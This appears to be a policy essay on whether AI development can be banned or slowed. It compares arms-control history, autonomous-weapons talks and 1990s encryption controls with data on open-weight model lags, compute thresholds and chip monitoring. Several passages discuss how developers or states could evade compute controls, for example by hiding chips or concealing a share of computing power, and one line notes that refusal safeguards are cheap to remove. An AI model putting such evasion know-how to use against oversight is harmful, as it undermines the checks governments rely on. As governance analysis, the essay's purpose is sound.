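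Scharre and Lamberth compared attempts at arms control from antiquity to the present. They conclude that a weapon's military value matters most in whether states give it up. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, but the states that have them keep them because nothing else is as effective. States more readily give up a weapon if it seems especially cruel, threatens to set off an expensive arms race, or does a job that another weapon can do.

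A ban that states want must also be workable. Scharre and Lamberth look for a clear line between what is allowed and what is not, a rule that armies can obey in practice, a way to check whether others are obeying it, and a small number of countries whose agreement is essential. Only a few of the cases they discuss meet all these conditions.

| Weapon | Rule | Reason to keep the weapon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
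| Crossbow | Popes forbade its use against Christians in 1097 and 1139 | It let a soldier with little training kill a knight | Armies used it widely by the end of the 12th century |
| Submarine | Treaties limited attacks on merchant ships | A submarine that obeyed the limits lost much of its advantage | The limits collapsed in wartime |
| Poison gas | States banned its use, and later its possession | It forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks | The ban has mostly held, though Syria's government gassed its own people |
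| Lasers that blind permanently | States banned them in 1995, before armies had deployed them | Very little, since lasers that dazzle temporarily do a similar job | The ban has held |
| Defences against ballistic missiles | The United States and the Soviet Union limited them in 1972 | They might protect a country from attack | The limits held until the United States withdrew in 2002 |

Crootof's list of factors, as Scharre and Lamberth report it, overlaps with theirs. A ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes needless suffering or harms soldiers and civilians indiscriminately, if the weapon is not very effective, and if other weapons can achieve the same ends. It also helps if the ban is narrow and clear, if it builds on an earlier rule, if the public cares, and if enough states, including the right ones, support it. Crootof stresses that public concern is far from decisive. Decades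 of campaigning, for example, have not persuaded the nuclear powers to disarm.

Scharre and Lamberth also find that complete bans on a weapon have usually worked better than complicated rules about when armies may use it. During the world wars, states that had accepted limits on bombing and submarine warfare gradually extended their attacks to forbidden targets. A commander can argue that a particular attack falls within such rules, but it is much harder to argue that using poison gas is consistent with a complete ban on it. This counts against the idea that requirements are always easier to enforce. However, states may agree to complete bans mainly on weapons they don't much need, and those bans would be easy to keep anyway. Complicated rules have also worked when only two countries had to agree and each could count the other's missiles by satellite.

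The legal status of an agreement seems to matter little. Scharre and Lamberth think fear of retaliation does more to restrain armies. Germany, for example, did not use poison gas in the Second World War against enemies that could respond in kind. Relying on fear of retaliation would be less reassuring for superintelligence if the first country to build it could prevent its rivals from retaliating.

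One weakness of early bans is that their drafters have to guess how the technology will develop. In 1899, states meeting at The Hague banned projectiles that spread poison gas. In the First World War, Germany released gas from canisters instead. Scharre and Lamberth therefore recommend defining a new weapon by its purpose, as the ban on blinding lasers does, rather than by technical details that may soon change. This advice is hard to apply to AI. Developers build general-purpose models for many purposes, so a ban on models intended to overthrow governments would cover almost nothing. A computing threshold does cover general-purpose models, but it is the kind of technical detail that goes out of date.

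Scharre and Lamberth doubt that states could ban all military AI, and compare such a ban to renouncing industrialisation in the late 19th century. They think narrower bans are possible, but an inspector who examines a weapon's software can't be sure the owner won't update it the next day. They suggest limiting things that outsiders can see and that change slowly, such as a drone's size or the chips used for training.

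### Autonomous weapons

Diplomats have spent more than a decade on one of these narrower proposals, which concerns autonomous weapons. These weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention once somebody has switched them on. Simple versions are already common, including landmines and ship defences that shoot down incoming missiles. The main fears are that more advanced ones will kill civilians because they can't tell civilians from soldiers, and that nobody will be responsible. Many states and even private groups could build a crude autonomous weapon from a commercial drone, although a sophisticated system is much harder to make.

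In 2016, the campaign organisation Human Rights Watch argued for banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before armies adopted them. It argued that armies would not keep to limits on use. Armies had used cluster bombs in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006, although supporters had defended the bombs by saying that an army could lawfully drop them on a military target in an empty desert. Under a complete ban, any use would be a violation, so nobody would have to investigate the circumstances of each attack. The stigma of a ban might also influence countries that had not joined it. Human Rights Watch expected armies to lose little from a ban, since remotely operated weapons can also be precise and keep soldiers out of danger.

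The last point is weaker when speed matters or an enemy jams the radio link to the operator. Human Rights Watch answered that simpler automatic systems can handle tasks such as missile defence, and that fast independent weapons could make a conflict escalate uncontrollably. But if enemy weapons act too quickly for human operators to respond, an army may lose more by obeying the ban than Human Rights Watch acknowledged.

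*The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015), a comment in the Yale Law Journal, argues for setting requirements rather than prohibiting the weapons. It points out that some uses, such as a robotic submarine patrolling an isolated part of the sea, pose almost no danger to civilians. Its model is a 1996 agreement on landmines, which lets armies lay mines but restricts where they may put them and how manufacturers may design them. A similar agreement on autonomous weapons could set minimum standards for sensors, require a way to switch the weapon off, and limit where commanders may send it.

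The comment's main evidence is that the United States, China, Russia and India refused to join the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines but have generally kept to the weaker 1996 rules. A requirement may save more civilians than a ban if the countries most likely to use a weapon would obey only the requirement. But the two rules may also have worked together. The comment concedes that a ban can create a norm that strengthens milder rules, and Crootof reports that in 2014 the United States promised to stop producing or acquiring the banned mines, aiming to comply with the 1997 treaty. The comment's doubts about banning useful weapons gained support in 2025, when Finland, Poland and the Baltic states, which all feared Russia, began to withdraw from the mine ban.

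Thomas Callender, then at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected in *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided* (2017) that a ban would bind only lawful nations. He pointed out that anybody could already buy small drones online and that ordinary phones could recognise faces. He argued that rogue states and terrorists would combine such parts whatever a treaty said, while law-abiding countries would have given up the means to defend themselves.

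Callender is probably right that a treaty wouldn't stop terrorists from building crude weapons, but terrorists would also ignore the rules he prefers, which require realistic testing and an appropriate level of human judgement. Armies also cause harm on a scale that few terrorists can match, so a ban that restrained only armies could still save many lives. Callender's objection is strongest if defenders need autonomous weapons to stop autonomous attacks. A treaty could address this by permitting systems that shoot down drones and forbidding those that target people.

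The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) proposes prohibiting those whose behaviour users can't adequately predict or explain, and those that target people directly. Armies could use other autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present, for a limited time and over a limited area, and people would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off. These rules would prohibit a drone that picks out individual soldiers but allow a missile defence on a warship.

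This plan forbids only the systems that the ICRC thinks no safeguard can make acceptable, and sets requirements for the rest. Compliance would still be hard to verify. Crootof notes that outsiders struggle to tell whether a weapon is autonomous, and cites conflicting reports about a South Korean sentry gun. The same drone may need a human decision to fire on one day and not on the next. Scharre and Lamberth mention that inspectors could more easily check a ban on all small armed drones, with or without autonomy. But armies now rely heavily on such drones, so they would lose much more under that ban.

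In 2015, Crootof thought a ban on autonomous weapons was unlikely to succeed. Of the eight factors Crootof considered, only the involvement of campaign groups clearly favoured a ban. Armies already had autonomous weapons, some did things no other weapon could, and the leading military powers showed no sign of giving them up.

Events have so far supported this prediction. In November 2026, the 128 states that belong to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 states supporting a binding agreement or open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The United States and Russia opposed a mandate for a treaty. The states agreed only that experts would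 work on an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and postponed deciding whether it would be binding.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text became weaker during the last night. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold, who supports a treaty, reports that Russia objected to both phrases.

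This is a problem for the Yale comment's argument as well as for supporters of a ban. The comment predicted that the major military powers would accept regulation more readily than prohibition. In Geneva, Russia reportedly resisted any mention of regulation or prohibition, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, still hopes the experts will work out which weapons states can forbid and which they can only regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Supporters of the landmine ban did this in the 1990s and got a strong treaty, but the largest military powers did not join it.

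### Strong encryption

Callender wrote that the "genie is already out of the bottle", and this turned out to be true of at least one technology, encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, the US government feared that criminals, terrorists and foreign governments would use strong encryption to escape wiretaps. It classed encryption as a munition, and companies generally couldn't export mass-market software with keys longer than 40 bits.

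A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. An intelligence agency could try them all, and soon others could too. In 1995, a French researcher took eight days to find a 40-bit key that protected a message sent with the Netscape browser. A 128-bit key, which customers in the United States could already use, has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many values.

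The controls applied to exports, so Americans remained free to make and use strong encryption. To keep access to their calls, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in 1993. Manufacturers would put the chip in telephones, and two government agencies would each hold half of its key. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen. The scheme was voluntary, and few people wanted a phone whose key the government held. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze showed that a user could defeat the chip's access system by trying at most 65,536 values of a short code, while still using its strong encryption. The government abandoned the chip within a few years.

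The export controls failed more slowly. Anyone with a computer could copy an encryption program, and anyone who also knew enough mathematics could write one. Phil Zimmermann released a free program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years but brought no charges. PGP's publishers printed its code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers. By 1999, a survey had found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

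Meanwhile, the benefits of encryption grew as shops and banks came to need it to do business online. American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and some judges held that the Constitution protects computer code as speech. In 2000, the government dropped most of the limits and let companies export ordinary consumer products after a technical review. As at Asilomar, a requirement replaced a near-prohibition, but this time mainly because the stricter rule no longer worked and cost too much.

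For several years, the export controls kept encryption weak in much of the world's popular software, which presumably helped American intelligence agencies. They also did lasting damage. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys designed for export in the 1990s, and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

Encryption is the clearest of these cases of a rule that failed because too many people could make the technology. It is a close precedent for trying to recall an AI model after its developer has published the weights. One programmer could write PGP at home, but nobody could train a frontier model that way, so encryption is a weaker precedent for a rule against training new ones. Encryption also protected its users from crime and surveillance, so the controls would have been hard to justify even if nobody had evaded them.

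### Abandoned technologies and missing evidence

These cases are a small part of the history of technological restraint. More than 30 countries have started or considered a nuclear weapons programme, but only nine have nuclear weapons today. The United States spent 15 years trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber before cancelling it in 1961. It also studied weapons that would scatter radioactive dust and gave them up without a treaty. Nobody built the bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller, which would have had the force of 10 billion tons of TNT, hundreds of thousands of times the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

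This longer list is evidence against the common belief that somebody always builds whatever is useful and possible. Some of these projects looked important, even inevitable, to their supporters. But we can learn much less from the list about what law can do. The nuclear bomber was expensive and dangerous to its own crew, and long-range missiles made it unnecessary. Bombs as large as Teller's would have had few military uses that smaller ones couldn't serve. Countries gave up nuclear weapons programmes for many reasons, including cost, changes of government and promises of protection from an ally. Even if a technology was illegal and nobody built it, we can't credit the law unless we know that somebody would otherwise have built it.

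The longest example of restraint involved no formal ban. Scharre and Lamberth describe how Japan, which had used tens of thousands of guns in the 1590s, almost stopped making them after the Tokugawa family took power in 1603. The government gathered the gunsmiths in one city, approved hardly any orders except its own, and paid them salaries whether they made guns or not. This lasted about 250 years, under a strong government with few foreign enemies. In 1853 an American fleet arrived with much heavier cannon, and Japan had no effective defence. Restraint was safe for Japan only while no rival came near, and the main worry about a country that stops developing AI alone is that it would be vulnerable to rivals in the same way.

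The record is also biased in ways that are hard to correct. Restraint looks rarer than it was because failed bans on terrible weapons become famous, while a project that officials quietly cancelled may survive only as a note in an archive. It can also look more common than it was if someone searching for examples counts every abandoned project, including those that would never have worked. Undiscovered programmes make the bans they violate look successful. Until 1989, a survey like this might have rated the Biological Weapons Convention much more highly.

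There are also too few cases to separate the possible causes. Permanently blinding lasers had little military value, a clear definition and an easy substitute, so we can't tell from their history which of these mattered most. Scharre and Lamberth chose their factors by studying past agreements, so those agreements can't be an independent test of the factors. Most of the cases also concern weapons, which governments buy, whereas advanced AI is a commercial product with hundreds of millions of users. No government has yet tried to prohibit a technology that so many people already rely on while a few companies are still building much stronger versions.

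## How fast AI capabilities spread and what could slow them

Anyone with suitable computers can now download an AI model about as capable as the best one on sale a few months ago, but only a few companies can build anything stronger than today's best. The argument that prohibition fails once a capability is widely available therefore applies to only some AI capabilities, and which ones it applies to keeps changing.

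### Which capabilities are already widespread

Once a model's weights are public, nobody can withdraw it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks on which Anthropic built its business. (In an agentic task, a model works through many steps on its own.) A law against possessing these models would be hard to enforce, as the controls on PGP were, because people in many countries have copies. A government could still stop companies from selling access to them, or forbid the publication of stronger ones. The US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026).

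Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with proprietary ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka calculated the time between the first day a proprietary model on public sale reached the same score on a common index of tests and the day the open-weight model's weights came out.

| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
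|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind and still the best open-weight model. Other measurements roughly agree. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, reports that the research group Epoch AI puts the average gap at about four months. Mozilla's own estimate, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, is 4.4 months.

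The laboratories' real lead is longer, because they also have models they haven't released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of figures Anthropic published in December, reports scores on the company's own capability index. Anthropic's best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 179.4, and a model it had internally in November scores 186.3. That gap is larger than the one between Fable 5 (June) and Fable 5.1 (late summer), so the internal model may be several months ahead of anything on sale.

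Whether a ban would come too late depends on the capability. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices build biological weapons. If open-weight models are four to six months behind in biology too, models of that strength are already public, and a ban on making them would mostly affect people who could download one anyway. So far, only a few laboratories have the models that are best at automating AI research. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so a ban on it would at first have to stop only the few developers near the frontier.

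The spread of capabilities also depends on a few decisions to publish model weights. Moonshot and Amazon each chose to release theirs, and a law could have stopped them. But a ban by the United States alone would have kept Amazon Ergo from the public without stopping the release of Moonshot's stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

Even if nobody published any weights, more developers would be able to build a given model each year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why, adapting an earlier argument about training data. They describe a model's performance p as

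p = fₐ(fₕ(i)),

where i is the money a developer spends on computing power for training, fₕ gives the number of operations that the money buys, and fₐ gives the performance that those operations produce. Chips get cheaper, which improves fₕ, and researchers find better training methods, which improves fₐ.

Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, and that better methods halved the computation needed for a standard image-recognition task about every nine months. Together, these rates halve the cost of training about every six and a half months, or cut it by a factor of roughly 160 in four years. The actual cost of training a system to classify 93% of the images correctly fell by a similar factor, from over $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021.

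Greater training efficiency has two effects. Developers with small budgets can reach a level of performance that only those with large budgets could afford before, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Large developers also get better performance for the same money, which is the performance effect. If efficiency doubles, a company that spends $10 million can train a model that used to cost $20 million, but it remains behind a company that spends $1 billion, which can now train a model that would have cost $2 billion.

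Leading developers have also been spending more. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's figures. If efficiency also rises sixfold a year, a leading developer's training run achieves as much as a run about 26 times the size of last year's would have at last year's efficiency. A developer whose computing power stays the same gains only the sixfold improvement.

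Pilz and colleagues therefore expect dangerous capabilities to appear first at the biggest developers and spread later. They conclude that overseeing those developers would address the most severe risks, at least for a time. This supports Toner's idea of using the interval to prepare. Those developers might also use their better models for defence, such as by finding software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. But Pilz and colleagues warn that biology may greatly favour attackers. In that case, a stronger model may not protect people from a pathogen designed with a weaker one.

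A ban on frontier training would stop the leaders from advancing, but by the same mechanism other developers would keep approaching the level the leaders had reached, unless the ban also slowed improvements in chips and methods.

### How long a limit on training would last

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a training run that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two.

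If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a developer who wants to finish training in 100 days would need about 29,000 chips today, 800 in two years and 22 in four. Inspectors can find a data centre with 29,000 chips by its size and electricity use, but 22 chips fit in a single rack. A law that forbids training runs above 10^25 operations would stop covering this model after about 15 months. The limit of 10^24 in the treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would cover it for about 31 months.

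The same arithmetic shows how quickly a small project could overtake leaders who had paused. A developer with a share s of the leaders' computing power catches up after

ln(1 ÷ s) ÷ ln(g) years,

where g is the yearly gain in efficiency.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Computing power for the same ability after two years | Catch-up time with 10% of the leaders' computing power | Catch-up time with 1% |
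|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 1/8 | 27 months | 53 months |
| 6-fold | 1/36 | 15 months | 31 months |
| 60-fold | 1/3,600 | 7 months | 13 months |

Carlsmith uses the rate in the top row, which comes from an older estimate that the necessary computing power halves every eight months. *The Closing Window* cites estimates ranging from threefold to 60-fold. A pause that lasts for years at the threefold rate might fail within months at the 60-fold rate.

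Recent evidence doesn't settle which rate is right. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures on how well its models predict text from the company's own code. Since early 2026, the models' error has fallen about seven times faster than from 2022 through 2025. But 机器之心 reports that the same analysis found no comparable acceleration in a broader measure of capability, so it would be a mistake to multiply the older estimates of efficiency by seven.

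A small project may also catch up more slowly than the table shows. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a change in a model's design makes a training run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient, but a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient. A developer with little computing power might therefore gain much less than a factor of 36 in two years.

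Research on better methods needs computing power too, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

If a law cut the computing power available for research by 90% everywhere, this model implies that progress would slow to about 35% of its former pace. A developer with 1% of the leaders' computing power would then need about seven years, instead of the 31 months it needs at a sixfold annual rate. A ban that limits research as well as large training runs could therefore last much longer, although it would also stop more harmless work. But AI systems may eventually do much of the research, which would increase the research labour in the model and shorten the delay again.

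### What Anthropic's figures mean for computing thresholds

Laws with computing thresholds are based on the assumption that the most capable models need the largest training runs. Anthropic's figures are evidence against this, since most of its 2026 models, including some at the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says that public estimates had typically been too high. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also says that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 operations.

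California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says this threshold alone can miss capable models and that it left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible than if it mainly burdened rivals.

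Other developers may still rely on larger runs. Our World in Data gives an estimate of about 9.4 × 10^26 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, more than nine times the threshold. About half of the notable models in the database have no figure, and many of those are the newest leading models.

A post in *backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) called Anthropic's figures bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying computing power. If a frontier model needs less computing power than people thought, unmonitored chips may soon be enough to train one. A commenter replied that this depends on how much computing power the more dangerous capabilities need. The figures also cover only "most" Claude models, which could leave out the strongest ones, and those may have taken more than 10^26 operations. The figures suggest that a secret project is more likely to succeed and that a pause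 could not last as long, but they don't show that a small group could already train the strongest models.

Chips still matter. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since laboratories need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A rule could therefore limit the total computing power a company uses to make models more capable, across all its runs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how to check compliance. Companies would log every job in their data centres, with its purpose and the hours of chip time it took. In the paper's illustration, a company uses 66% of its computing power to make AI more capable if it isn't slowing down, and 20% if it is.

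Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could get around simple logs, but think that further audits could limit the error to about 6%. If a company hid even 6% of its computing power in a secret project, and efficiency rose sixfold a year, then after about 19 months the project would match the company's full capacity at the start of the slowdown. Auditors would also have to look beyond the best-known laboratories, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

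Kaplan would measure what models can do after training and how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside evaluators working inside the laboratories. On 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to 机器之心. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best public models by 93 days, and six weeks is nearly half of that, so a company that often delays alone could lose its lead quickly.

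### The controls a government would need

*The Closing Window* considers what governments would need in order to stop the development of advanced AI if they later decided that they should. Peter Barnett wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports a ban. It describes a system in which governments would:

- forbid training runs above a set amount of computing power
- gather all but small clusters of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor
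- use devices on the chips to detect forbidden training and tampering
- track the production of chips, so that new ones go only to monitored data centres
- restrict research that would let people train dangerous models with less computing power or on scattered chips

Each country would apply these rules at home and let other countries check that it did. People could keep using existing models, which would make the restrictions less burdensome.

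AI's dependence on chips gives governments an advantage. A few factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips, using equipment and memory from a handful of suppliers, and most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Barnett thinks tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding those already sold. A country that expected a ban might also secretly stockpile chips first, or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

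If countries stopped trusting the devices on the chips, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that no power was reaching them. This check would be easy, but people would also be unable to use existing models.

*The Closing Window* also rates how hard it would be to undo each development that could put these controls out of reach.

| Development | Could governments reverse it? |
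|---|---|
| AI chips spread to many owners or hidden sites | With difficulty |
| Developers learn to train one model across many small clusters | With difficulty |
| Better methods or new designs reduce the computing power needed | Almost impossible |
| Someone trains or publishes a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| People and businesses come to depend on advancing AI | With difficulty |
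| Companies lobby against restraint, or countries refuse inspections | Yes |

Governments can hardly reverse the spread of knowledge and finished models, because people can copy both. Political obstacles are easier to undo in principle. A government that currently rejects inspections could change its mind after a disaster, but it couldn't make researchers forget a better way to train models. This is a good reason to control chips before there is agreement on a ban.

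### Why preventing training is easier than containing a model

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. Stopping the use of a dangerous model therefore means monitoring far more people than preventing its training, because a government has to find every small cluster that could run it rather than watch only large data centres. *The Closing Window* concludes that never training such a model would be much less burdensome.

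Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival that no copies remain. The weights of the best open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. The developer also makes many copies during normal training, on different chips and at different stages. Even if it kept honest records of them all, a thief or an employee might have extracted the weights from the hardware. Other countries would therefore have reason to keep watching the developer long after it said it had deleted the model.

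This is a strong argument for applying a rule before training, but the rule need not be a permanent prohibition. A rule that prohibits each training run until the developer proves it safe would also act in time, if that proof were reliable. The comparison of costs also leaves out the value of the harmless models that a limit on training would stop.

The immediate recommendations in *The Closing Window* are mostly requirements. Governments would require manufacturers to build location tracking into new AI chips and developers to report on capabilities and accidents. They would also protect whistleblowers, fund research on monitoring, limit exports of chipmaking equipment and start talks with rivals. These measures would make it possible to halt AI development later without halting it now. A legislator who doubts that a ban is necessary could support most of them for the same reason that Winter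 and Bullock want governments to build their capacity.

One recommendation is that governments discourage sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large companies instead. That would keep the chips where inspectors can find them, but it would also increase the concentration of power that Howard fears.

### Monitoring research

Carlsmith considers algorithmic progress one of the biggest uncertainties about international restraint. Research into better training methods is harder for inspectors to spot than a large data centre because it needs much less equipment. Even if the United States were confident that China wasn't building new data centres, it might not know whether a secret state programme was improving algorithms on chips that inspectors had missed.

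*The Closing Window* suggests keeping track of AI researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. Relatively few people can now advance the frontier of AI, so others might notice if many of them left to join a secret programme. This would work less well if researchers moved to uncooperative countries, and much less well if AI systems could do the research.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about enforcing research limits within one country, because governments already forbid some biological and chemical weapons research and the threat of punishment deters most people. Enforcing them in a rival country is much harder. To be highly confident that no illegal project existed anywhere, governments would need surveillance that Carlsmith finds much more frightening than monitoring chips.

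International licensing would also raise concerns about secrecy. A domestic regulator can examine a company's secret methods and keep them from its competitors. But if an international body had to approve an American project, the Americans would expect any Chinese staff to pass on what they learned. Those methods could then help the secret projects that the agreement was meant to prevent. A complete halt avoids this, since nobody has to submit plans for approval, but it provides no way to resume development once doing so is safe.

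Overall, Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling computing power, especially if it tightened its limits as methods improved. Pauses lasting decades look much less feasible. A few years is still far longer than the few months that Kapoor and Narayanan expect from restrictions on access to existing models. The two estimates are compatible because restricting access leaves rivals free to train their own models, whereas Carlsmith's coalition would stop them.

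### Removing a capability during training

A developer that plans to publish a model has to build in any safeguards before release, because it can't control the model afterwards. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, from The Next Web (2026), reports that the removal reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

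Safeguards that only teach a model to refuse requests are cheap to remove, as CFG's figure of $200 suggests. Safeguards that leave a model without certain knowledge are probably harder to undo, because someone would have to collect suitable material and teach it to the model. They therefore suit open-weight models better, and a law could require them.

But the effect in this case was modest. The new model failed 19% of the test's tasks, instead of the 9.5% it would have failed otherwise, yet it kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over its predecessor. This is probably because hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove. The method may work better for dangers that depend on specialised facts, such as how to make a particular pathogen more infectious. A legislator who required developers to filter their data would still have to expect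 each new generation of open-weight models to pose a much greater hacking danger than the last.

### The dispute over cryptography research

In December 2026, the US government reportedly tried to slow the spread of a capability by restricting research. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects private messages and payments. The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, had asked both companies to pause this research. A small team coordinating with the agency would do any further work, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

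The companies responded on 5 December with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which announced no pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The companies set these restrictions and safeguards as requirements for themselves, in place of the temporary prohibition the NSA reportedly wanted.

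In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

Based on the measured lags, an open-weight model might be able to find one of these weaknesses three to six months after a publicly available model could. The lag would be somewhat longer if the discovery required one of the laboratories' stronger internal models. Replacing a widely used encryption method usually takes years. A pause at two American companies would therefore probably delay the people who design replacements more than it would delay a determined foreign government, which could do the research with its own models.

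Keeping the details of an attack secret is easier to justify. Anyone who reads a published attack can use it at once, while someone who only has a capable model must still look in the right place and recognise what the model has found. Secrecy could give engineers a few extra months to repair the most important systems, if the companies tell them what to repair.
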